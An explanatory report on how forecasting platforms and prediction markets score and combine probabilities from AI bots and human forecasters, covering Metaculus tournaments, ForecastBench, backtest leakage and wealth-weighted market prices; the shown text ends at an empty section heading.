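# Combining Forecasts from AI Bots and Human Forecasters

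## How platforms collect, score and combine forecasts

A forecasting platform gathers many people's probabilities for the same future event, such as an election result or an interest-rate decision, and combines them into one published probability, called the aggregate. Individual mistakes partly cancel out, so the aggregate is usually more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it.

Some contributors are now forecasting bots, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that submit probabilities without a human approving each one. In a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Metaculus found that the best bots, taken together, scored close to a team of paid human forecasters.

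A platform that collects forecasts from both people and bots has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose ten people put an event at 70% and forty bots put it at 40%. Averaging all fifty forecasts gives 46%, weighting the two groups equally gives 55%, and leaving out the bots gives 70%. These differences come only from the weighting rule, and a reader who sees only the published number cannot tell which rule the platform used.

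### Markets and forecasting sites

Prediction markets collect forecasts through trading. On Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, people buy and sell "Yes" and "No" contracts on an event. A contract pays $1 if its side is right and nothing otherwise. According to Sports Illustrated's *What Is Kalshi?*, contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, and a price of 73 cents implies a probability of 73%. Kalshi's main rival, Polymarket, displays as the probability the midpoint between the best offer to buy (the bid) and the best offer to sell (the ask). In an example from Polymarket's *Prices Orderbook*, a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents give a displayed probability of 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. Manifold runs similar markets with play money.

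Real-money exchanges handle large sums. Kalshi's trading volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which are bets on several outcomes at once. Politics is a small part of the business. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that traders on the two exchanges put a combined $2.7 billion into the 2026 US midterm elections.

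Other sites ask forecasters directly for a probability. On Metaculus, a forecaster moves a slider to, say, 35%, and can change the number until the question closes. Metaculus combines the entries into a public aggregate, the Community Prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the research organisation RAND has since closed, worked similarly and asked for a written rationale with each number. Over seven seasons, RAND collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people and used the aggregates in its policy research.

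A forecasting site's staff choose the formula that combines forecasts, so they can exclude bots, count them at half weight or count them fully. Nobody makes that choice in a prediction market. Traders buy when they think an event is more likely than its price implies, and this raises the price by an amount that depends on how much money they spend, whether they are people or bots.

### What a bot does with a question

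Bots differ widely in how much they do before they answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places them on a continuum. At the simple end, a language model receives one prompt and returns one forecast. At the other end, it searches the open web, calls other programs and revises its forecast as results come in. The code that organises these steps around the model is called the scaffold.

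Metaculus's own bots are among the simpler ones, and their design is public. Metaculus entered dozens of them in the spring 2026 season, using the same basic prompt with different language models to compare the models. One typical question was whether OpenAI would file the papers for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. A bot's code fetches each question from the site and requests recent articles on it from a news service, AskNews. It then fills in a fixed template with the question's title, some background, the exact conditions for a Yes, the fine print, a summary of the news and today's date. The news summary and the date matter because a language model's training data stop at some earlier date, and without them the model might treat outdated information as current.

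Metaculus opens the prompt with a bit of theatre: "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job." The model then has to write four short things before it gives any number:

- how much time is left until the answer is known
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed
- a scenario that ends in No
- a scenario that ends in Yes

If nothing changed, the answer to the OpenAI question would be No, because the company had not filed. The prompt includes the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model must end its response with a line in a fixed format that gives its probability from 0 to 100. The code extracts that number and submits it, with the model's reasoning as a comment.

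Outside competitors build more around the model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several kinds of research in parallel, including two commercial search services and a tool that takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. It then combines several runs into one forecast. Metaculus reported after the last quarter of 2024 that an earlier winner, pgodzinai, took three forecasts from one model and five from another, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the remaining six. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots combine several forecasts in a similar way, and most also cap their forecasts to keep them from getting too close to 0% or 100%. The single forecast a bot submits to the platform is therefore often already an aggregate of several.

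*Deploying a Forecasting Bot* reports that running Metaculus's template bot unmodified cost about 11 cents per question. At that price, forecasting each question once in a season of 300 to 500 questions costs roughly $33 to $55. A crowd of bots is therefore weak evidence that a lot of separate work went into the forecasts, unlike a crowd of people who each spent an evening on the question.

### Who may enter

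Metaculus runs its main bot tournament three times a year. Under the basic rules for 2026, given in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, bots must forecast with no human in the loop, and each user may have only one prize-eligible bot. Each forecast must come with a comment explaining the reasoning. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of it, and to let a Metaculus employee inspect the code.

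When the series began in 2024, Metaculus explained what "no human in the loop" meant. The owner's personal view of a question could not influence the bot's forecast. Owners could not look at what the bot was about to forecast on an open question and then adjust the program, since that would bring in human judgment indirectly. They also could not paste in forecasts by hand. They could start the program by hand every morning and improve it mid-season using questions that had already closed.

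In contests for people, bots cannot win prizes unless the particular contest permits it, under the general competition rules of Metaculus (2025). The Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for humans, lets bots compete but not win prizes, so bot makers can use it to compare their bots with people. The smaller Market Pulse tournament does pay bots, according to Metaculus's announcement of the summer 2026 season.

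People can still use AI to make forecasts that are counted as human. Metaculus allows AI tools as long as the final entry reflects the forecaster's own decisions and understanding, which is hard to check from outside. RAND allowed AI tools for research if the forecaster credited them, and reserved the right to remove posts that appeared to come straight from a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot for a probability, finds it reasonable and enters it, the forecast still counts as human. An aggregate "without bots" may therefore contain quite a lot of machine forecasting, and neither site's rules provide a way to measure how much.

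### Four scores, one question

To weight forecasters by skill, a platform first needs to measure it. Four scores are common in comparisons of bots and people.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. RAND used it, and weather forecasters do too.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

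The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of all the others, multiplied by 100. The peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero.

The head-to-head score compares two forecasters or teams. It is 100 times the average difference between their log scores on the questions they share. When Metaculus compares bots with people, it subtracts the people's log score from the bots', so a negative number means the bots did worse.

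Take a bot at 60% and a Pro forecaster at 80% on a single question, with nobody else taking part. (Pro forecasters are people whom Metaculus pays to forecast because of their strong records.)

| Score | Bot (60%), if Yes | Pro (80%), if Yes | Bot (60%), if No | Pro (80%), if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Log | −0.51 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Peer | −28.8 | +28.8 | +69.3 | −69.3 |
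| Head-to-head, bot against Pro | −28.8 | – | +69.3 | – |

The Pro scores better on every measure if the event happens, but the bot scores better by a wider margin if it doesn't, because the Pro gave the event a higher probability.

With only two forecasters, the bot's peer score equals its head-to-head score. If a third person forecasts 20% and the event happens, the bot's peer score rises from −28.8 to +40.5, because the bot is now also compared with a much worse forecast. Its head-to-head score against the Pro stays at −28.8. A peer score therefore depends on the other forecasters, and a bot's peer score in a field of weak bots can't be used as its score against people.

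For a sense of scale, suppose every event in a series has a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who guesses 30% or 70% at random loses about 9 points per question, on average, to one who always answers 50%.

The Brier and log scores penalize extreme forecasts differently. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, while the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a log score of −4.6, and one who gives 99.9% gets −6.9. If the event does happen, forecasting 99.9% instead of 99% improves the score by less than 0.01. This is a good reason for bot makers to limit how extreme their forecasts can be, since one confident mistake can cancel the gains from many good answers.

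Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole life of a question, so an early forecast counts for longer. In its bot tournaments, it mainly uses spot scores, which count only the forecast in place at one set time.

### Why honest reporting pays

Scoring would be of little use if forecasters could raise their expected scores by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a platform awarded points equal to the probability a forecaster gave the correct outcome. This rule would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely would expect 0.68 points from reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.80 from reporting 100% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0).

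Under a proper score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. If the forecaster believes q and reports r, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when r equals q. With a belief of 80%, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.16, against 0.17 for a report of 90% and 0.20 for one of 60%. The log score, where higher is better, also favors the honest report, with expected scores of −0.50 for 80%, −0.54 for 90% and −0.59 for 60%. The peer score keeps this property because it subtracts other people's results, which the forecaster's own report does not change.

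Prize money can slightly weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. A forecaster with a total near zero can therefore gain a little by exaggerating their forecasts, because falling further below zero loses them no money. Metaculus regards this as an edge case and considers the scheme effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions.

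### From many forecasts to one

The simplest aggregate is the mean, which is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted. For a weighted mean, the platform multiplies each forecast by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

Suppose five forecasters give 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. Then the one at 60% switches to 1%, perhaps because of a software fault or news the others have missed.

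| Aggregate | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Median | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Weighted mean, switcher has a quarter of a normal weight | 71.8% | 68.3% |
| Weighted mean, switcher has four times a normal weight | 66.3% | 36.8% |

The median does not change, though it would have fallen to 65% if the forecaster at 80% had switched instead. A platform wants this stability if the 1% came from a broken bot, but loses useful information if it came from the only forecaster who had read the morning's announcement. The mean falls by about 12 points whichever source the 1% came from. A weighted mean can do better than either the median or the mean, but only if the weights reflect who tends to be right, and it does much worse if a large weight goes to the wrong forecaster.

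For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median forecast, both for its public number and when it combines several bots into a team. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), its crowd forecast started as a plain mean, with a plan to give more weight over time to the people with the best records.

Wealth weighting is one of the two main ways to set the weights in a combined forecast. It gives each participant influence in proportion to the money they stake, as a market price does. Past accuracy then affects the weights only indirectly, through what traders have won or lost and how much they are willing to risk.

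Track-record weighting gives more influence to participants who scored better on past questions. The platform has to choose the weighting formula and decide how many resolved questions a new bot needs before its scores affect its weight.

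## How accurate bots are compared with people

On questions that resolve within weeks or a few months, the best bots of 2026 forecast about as well as the best people, though the measurements are too rough to show which group is more accurate. Most bots are a good deal worse. Most of the evidence comes from contests on Metaculus and from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

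FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for bots, includes a contest between a bot team and a team of Pro forecasters. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held from January to April 2026. Metaculus opened 327 questions to the bots and also gave ten Pros 100 of them, sampled at random within some scheduling limits. One was too ambiguous to score, which left 99 shared questions. Typical tournament questions were whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1 (it was) and what a gallon of gasoline would cost in the US in April ($4.103).

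The Pros had three days for each question, and they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of those three days. Metaculus kept the Pro tournament private so that no bot could copy from it, and it hid the bots' forecasts too.

Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 scored questions that the Pros never saw and put the top ten on the bot team. Choosing them by their scores on the 99 shared questions would have rewarded luck on those same questions. The Pros had also qualified on past results. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts into one for each question, using its usual median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numeric ones.

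The contest compares fully automated forecasting with skilled people who can work together and use whatever software they like. Metaculus lets human forecasters use AI tools, and de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use them for research.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
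| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The confidence interval is the range of true average gaps that fit the results reasonably well, since a different set of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935. The rough interval in the last row is derived from that p-value.

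If the Pro team gave 60% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a gap of −20.03 would mean the bot team gave it about 49%, and a gap of −1.25 would mean about 59%.

Nearly all of the bots' gains on the Pros came between the second quarter of 2025 and early 2026. Over the first four contests, the bots showed no clear progress against the Pros, and Metaculus notes that a constant true gap of about 15 points would fit all four results. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by so much on 93 shared questions that Metaculus put the probability of such a lead arising by luck at 0.00001.

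### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

For spring 2026, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally accurate, luck alone would give the Pros a lead at least this big about a quarter of the time, which is too often to conclude that the Pros were really better. But the data also fit a true Pro lead of 4 points or a true bot lead of 2, because both lie inside the interval. Metaculus warns readers not to confuse the result with a tie.

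The gap between the teams' scores varied widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, judging by the width of the spring interval. With that much variation and 99 questions, a true Pro lead of 3 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Measuring the gap to within 1 point would take around 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons at the spring rate.

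Showing that the teams are equal would require a different test, in which the whole interval must lie within a range too small to matter, say −2 to 2 points. Neither 2026 season passes. Summer's score is closer to zero than spring's, but its interval is wider, so it is the weaker evidence of equality. As Wilson points out, the difference between the two seasons could easily be noise (p = 0.784). Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a Pro lead of about 1 point and an interval of roughly −4 to 2.

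One spring result looks better for the Pros, who scored higher than the bot team on 64% of the questions. That would be very unlikely if each question were a coin flip. The bots made up for it by winning some questions by large margins.

Counting wins can mislead, though, because it favors bold forecasters. Suppose every event in a series has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 90% while another always says 70%. The first gets the better score on four questions out of five, but the second has the better average log score (−0.53 against −0.54) because the first scores so badly on the fifth question. The average score is a better measure of accuracy, and by that measure the spring teams were close.

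### Individual rankings and question types

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. The bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came tenth and eleventh, ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, according to Wilson, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten.

The Pros' lead looks larger here than in the team contest, partly because combining bots makes them more accurate. In spring, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while the bot team trailed by 1.25. The Pros also read each other's forecasts all season, which probably helped the weaker Pros.

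Missed questions also affect a forecaster's rank, because Metaculus ranks by total score. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points per question would have put it fifth, although with so few questions the interval around that average ran from 11 to 35. The gap between the top Pro, in first place, and GreeneiBot2, in tenth, is also uncertain, because much of their intervals overlap (18.9 to 31.7 and 14.4 to 26.5). Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

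The spring results also differed by type of question:

| Question type | Shared questions, spring 2026 | Bot team's score, Q2 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | 27 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The samples are too small to show that bots are now better than people at forecasting numbers. Nine multiple-choice questions provide almost no evidence, and Metaculus gave no confidence interval for the numeric questions with a continuous scale because there were only 21 of them and the scores were not close enough to a normal distribution. It advised readers not to put much faith in any of these breakdowns.

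Numeric questions can also favor bots. Forecasters answer them with a curve that spreads probability over the possible values. If the answer has to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can raise its score without knowing more about aircraft by putting spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between. People have to shape their curves by clicking on a screen, so they can't easily do the same. Metaculus switches such questions to a different format when it spots the problem, but any it missed would have inflated the bots' scores.

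### Better models and better scaffolds

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from the language models. Of the 65 bots that Metaculus itself ran in spring 2026, the best used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model work for longer before it answers. It averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, while the same model at its standard setting averaged 4.6. The higher setting scored better in all eight such pairs that Metaculus tried, but the pairs all answered the same questions, so the eight results are not independent.

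The scaffold, meaning the code built around a model, now matters more than it used to. Metaculus's simple bots are a useful yardstick because their prompt has barely changed since 2024. One of them won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the next quarter. The best simple bot then dropped to 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The models inside these bots were improving during that time, so other competitors must have been gaining more from their scaffolds. Seven of the top ten bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists.

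It is harder to say which parts of a scaffold help. Metaculus surveyed bot makers and received 58 responses. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with a good score (0.42), but none of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant correlation after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Switching search services made no clear difference either.

Ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialized systems, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander expected the chatbots to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

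### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people share one leaderboard. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, and *AI Forecasting in 2026*, its review of research on the subject, gives their places:

| Season | Model behind the bot | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
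| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

A place in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants overstates how accurate these bots are compared with people, because most entrants answer only some of the questions and so collect few points. Among people who kept participating in the contest, the bots beat between a quarter and a half.

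Specialized bots have done much better. One from the forecasting company Mantic came fourth in fall 2025. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that a bot from another company, Preseen, had come third that spring, behind two people. When it was published, Metaculus users saw only a 15% chance that any bot would win the summer Cup.

The bot laertes led the Cup standings that de Neufville published on August 20, with 661 points. A person, benshindel, was second with 621. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places. The season was still running, so the final order may have been different. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and has an interest in bots looking good, nonetheless described Cup placings as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The fall season Metaculus is now running ends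 on January 1, 2027.

According to Alexander, a season of the Cup has about fifty questions, which leaves a lot of room for luck in the rankings. In the spring Pro contest, a strong forecaster's score had a standard deviation of about 30 points from question to question. Suppose the difference between two Cup entrants' scores varies by the same amount, and one entrant is truly better by 2 points per question. The better entrant would still finish behind the other about a third of the time over fifty questions, and about 7% of the time over 500.

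The winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as skilled. If twenty equally skilled forecasters each had a standard deviation of 30 points and their luck was independent, the winner would average about 8 points per question more than their skill alone would earn. In August, laertes led by a total of 40 points, which is about what a single question can produce. If an event happens, someone who stayed at 90% scores 40 points more than someone who stayed at 60%.

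Rankings change from season to season. Partway through the summer season, only two people and two bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut was down in 40th place. Several different bots have ranked near the top over several seasons, which is stronger evidence of bots' accuracy than any single placing.

Bots may be stronger in some subjects than others. Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, the Metaculus tournament on financial questions. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. That guess relied partly on what company founders said about their own trading profits, which is a reason for some caution. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench.

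### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably become as accurate on it as superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

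The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Software generates the dataset questions from sources such as Yahoo Finance and the economic database FRED, using fixed templates. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND. The institute regards market questions as the better test of judgment in some ways, because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions suit a program that can look up a long history and calculate how often something happens.

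AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median, which the institute said no AI had done before.

The claim of parity covers both kinds of questions together and has the same weakness as the spring result on Metaculus, because it rests on a failure to detect a difference. For each of the four systems, the institute could not reject the hypothesis that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data show hardly any sign of a gap for Cassi's system. They suggest that the superforecasters were more accurate than the other three,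 but do not settle the matter.

A bigger problem is that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the superforecasters and the current AI systems have not answered the same questions. To compare them, the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. If the 2026 questions were easier than the method assumes, the bots will look better than they should. The institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but does not seem to have published results by early December.

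The published scores are also hard to compare over time. According to *The Copier Line*, a critique from August 2026, the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because a number used to set the scale had changed, although their underlying score had not changed since July 2024. In Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in about March 2026. Those two figures can be compared with each other, but not with figures from July.

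Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that bots have caught up, but its objections still need an answer. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some of the market questions are look-up questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A bot can forecast both fairly well from sports statistics and temperature records. If most market questions are like this, Cassi's lead on them is weak evidence of good judgment, but two examples don't show that most are.

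*The Copier Line* reports that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark has demonstrably beaten market prices, which forecasters can see when they answer these questions.

The benchmark also favors people because it compares one AI with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, as a reader complained in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. An AI that matches that median would probably beat most individual superforecasters. This complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which already combines forecasts from several models.

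It is not yet clear whether bots will surpass the best human forecasters or stay near their level, since two seasons of scores near zero are consistent with either outcome. Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which skill cannot remove, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. Alexander found no decisive argument against this, but expected bots to be well past the best humans by mid-2027 if the trend continued.

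Bots can do far more research on each question than a person has time for, and this advantage should last. De Neufville, whose work for Preseen is again a reason to be cautious about the claim, estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. In one case, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also lists weaknesses, including that bots can't open some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are too confident in their own reasoning.

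### Tests on questions that have already resolved

All the results so far come from live questions, where nobody knew the outcome when the forecasts came in. Bot makers also run backtests, in which a bot forecasts past events as though they had not happened yet. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in an afternoon, and the bot maker can rerun it after changing the bot. A live tournament takes months, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions because the web has changed.

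In a backtest, the answer can leak to the bot. The language model may have read about the event during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that ForecastBench avoids this risk by asking only about events whose outcomes are still unknown. A backtest can avoid it by using a model whose training data end before the event, but the answer can still leak through search. For example, if a bot may read only articles from before March, a page first published in February could still give away the result through a correction added in April or a sidebar of recent headlines.

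The choice of questions can also leak information. People who write questions after the fact tend to think of things that happened, because those were in the news, so a bot that leans towards Yes would score well even without forecasting skill. In Metaculus's spring tournament, by contrast, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No.

A few leaked answers are enough to make a comparison unreliable. If a bot that normally gives 60% to the correct outcome finds the answers to 10 questions out of 100 and gives those answers 99%, its average log score rises by 0.05. That is 5 points on the head-to-head scale, or four times the gap between the Pros and the bots in spring 2026. A company's claim to beat superforecasters in a backtest is therefore much weaker evidence than a similar result from a live tournament.

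Backtests are more useful for comparing two versions of the same bot, because both are exposed to the same leaks. But the version that searches more thoroughly will find more leaked answers, so it can score higher on the backtest without being more accurate on live questions.

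## Weighting by money: what a market price does with bots

A bot's weight in a market price depends on how much money it has and how much of that money it bets. Under one standard set of assumptions, the price equals the average of the traders' forecasts weighted by their wealth, and accurate traders gain weight by winning money from the others. Real markets break those assumptions in several ways, some of which matter more for bots than for people.

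### How a price averages forecasts

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) sets out the standard model, in which each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. This rule, called Kelly betting, gives the fastest compound growth over a long series of bets. A trader who maximized expected dollars instead would stake all their money on each favorable bet and eventually lose it.

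Take a trader with wealth w who gives an event probability p. Yes contracts cost π, as a fraction of a dollar. If the trader spends a fraction f of their wealth on them, they end up with w(1 − f + f/π) if the event happens and w(1 − f) if it doesn't. The expected logarithm of wealth is highest when

f = (p − π) / (1 − π).

A trader whose probability is below the price buys No contracts, using the same formula with 1 − p in place of p and 1 − π in place of π. In both cases, the trader's wealth is multiplied by p/π if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − π) if it doesn't.

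Traders only win money from each other, so their total wealth doesn't change. If the event happens, the sum of w × p/π across all traders must therefore equal the sum of w. The only price π that satisfies this is the sum of w × p divided by the sum of w, which is the wealth-weighted mean of the forecasts.

Suppose people hold $900 and all give an event a 50% chance, while a bot holds $100 and gives it a 70% chance. The price is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70%, or 52%. The bot bets 37.5% of its money, which buys about 72 Yes contracts. The people take the other side and risk about $35.

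| | Bot's wealth | People's wealth | Price if the same forecasts come up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | $100.0 | $900.0 | 52.0% |
| If the event happens | $134.6 | $865.4 | 52.7% |
| If it doesn't | $62.5 | $937.5 | 51.3% |

### How winnings change the weights

The ratio of the bot's wealth to the people's wealth rises by a factor of 1.4 (0.7/0.5) each time an event happens and falls by a factor of 0.6 (0.3/0.5) each time one doesn't. If 70% is the true rate on every question, the logarithm of this ratio grows by about 0.082 per question on average. The bot starts with a ninth of the people's money, so it catches up when the logarithm has grown by ln 9, or about 2.2. That takes about 27 questions if they come one after another and the bot leaves all its winnings in the market.

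Luck still matters a lot over 27 questions. By then the bot has caught up in 58% of cases, but in 16% it has a smaller share of the money than it started with, even though its forecasts were right all along and the people's were wrong.

Beygelzimer and colleagues note that this transfer of money follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each trader's share of the money acts as the probability that this trader is the one to believe. In their simulation, 100 traders bet on the same kind of event 150 times. The price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far, even though no trader changed their forecast.

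They also prove a limit on how far the price's total log score can fall behind any trader's. A trader's final share of the money is their starting share multiplied by e raised to the power of their lead over the price in total log score. No share can exceed 100%, so the lead can never exceed ln(1/starting share). The people in the example start with 90% of the money, so the price can fall at most 0.105 behind their own forecasts, however bad the bot is and however many questions the market covers. On Metaculus's scale, that is 10.5 points over the whole life of the market.

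A strong argument for weighting by money is that a bad bot in a market runs out of money, while in a simple average it does damage on every question until somebody removes it. The number of bots doesn't matter either, because forty bots with the same forecast and $100 between them move the price no further than one bot with $100.

### Where money and accuracy come apart

If the bot's owner deposits another $900 before the first question, the bot holds $1,000 of the $1,900 in the market. The price rises from 52% to 60.5%, even though nobody has learned anything about the event. The bot would have needed about 28 questions to earn the same weight through accurate forecasting.

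The deposit also weakens the guarantee. The people's starting share drops to 47%, so the price can now fall 0.75 behind their forecasts instead of 0.105. If the owner tops up the account after every loss, there is no limit to how far the price can fall behind. Conversely, an owner who withdraws the profits after every win stops an excellent bot from gaining weight.

A bot's weight in a market price can easily depend more on deposits than on skill, because many customers can fund the same program. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market where users funded 3,505 accounts, all running on a single language model, Qwen3-235B. Those agents were not trading on events, but many accounts in a prediction market could also run on one model, and its weight in the price would then reflect its popularity with customers.

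A trader's influence on the price also depends on how much it bets. If the bot in the original example bets half the Kelly amount, it affects the price as though it had $50, and the price is 51.1%. Many gamblers bet less than the full Kelly amount for safety. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that half-Kelly betting is the same as moving one's forecast halfway to the market price and then betting in full. In the *ForecastGym* (2026) experiments, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made a similar adjustment when shown the market price, keeping about half of its disagreement with the market.

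A bot that bets twice the Kelly amount pushes the price to 53.6%, so it has more influence at first. But its typical wealth then shrinks by about 3% per question, even if its 70% forecast is exactly right. The bot would gradually lose influence over the price because its code makes its bets too large.

Some developers don't let the language model control bet sizing. In Raven-Agent, a bot that traded on a live Polymarket account, fixed rules set the size of each bet and the model can't override them, according to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026). Careful bet sizing is easier for a program than for most people, which could give bots more weight than their forecasts deserve. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a Kelly bettor can end up with the money even when traders who bet differently have better forecasting records.

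Fees keep some information out of the price. If a contract costs 52 cents and the fee is 2 cents, a trader who puts the event at 53% has no reason to buy. The live Kalshi bot in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) skips any market it has already traded in unless the price has moved far enough since. This saves fees, but it also keeps small changes in the bot's forecast from affecting the price. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi trading and found that naive trading could lose money through fees and bad settlements, while fee-aware strategies could stay competitive.

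Traders can also get rich without forecasting the events a policymaker cares about. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk (2026), and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. By March 2026, Polymarket users were trading $30 million to $40 million a day in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down over periods as short as five minutes (*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). The markets on AI that Asterisk found had a total volume of about $25 million.

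Speed alone can be enough to make money on the shortest contracts. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, describes a Polymarket account that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month. The account tracked cryptocurrency exchanges and bought 15-minute contracts before Polymarket's prices adjusted. If its owner then bet the winnings on an AI bill in Congress, the bill's market price would give great weight to a trader who had a fast data connection but no record of forecasting legislation.

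### Manski's objection

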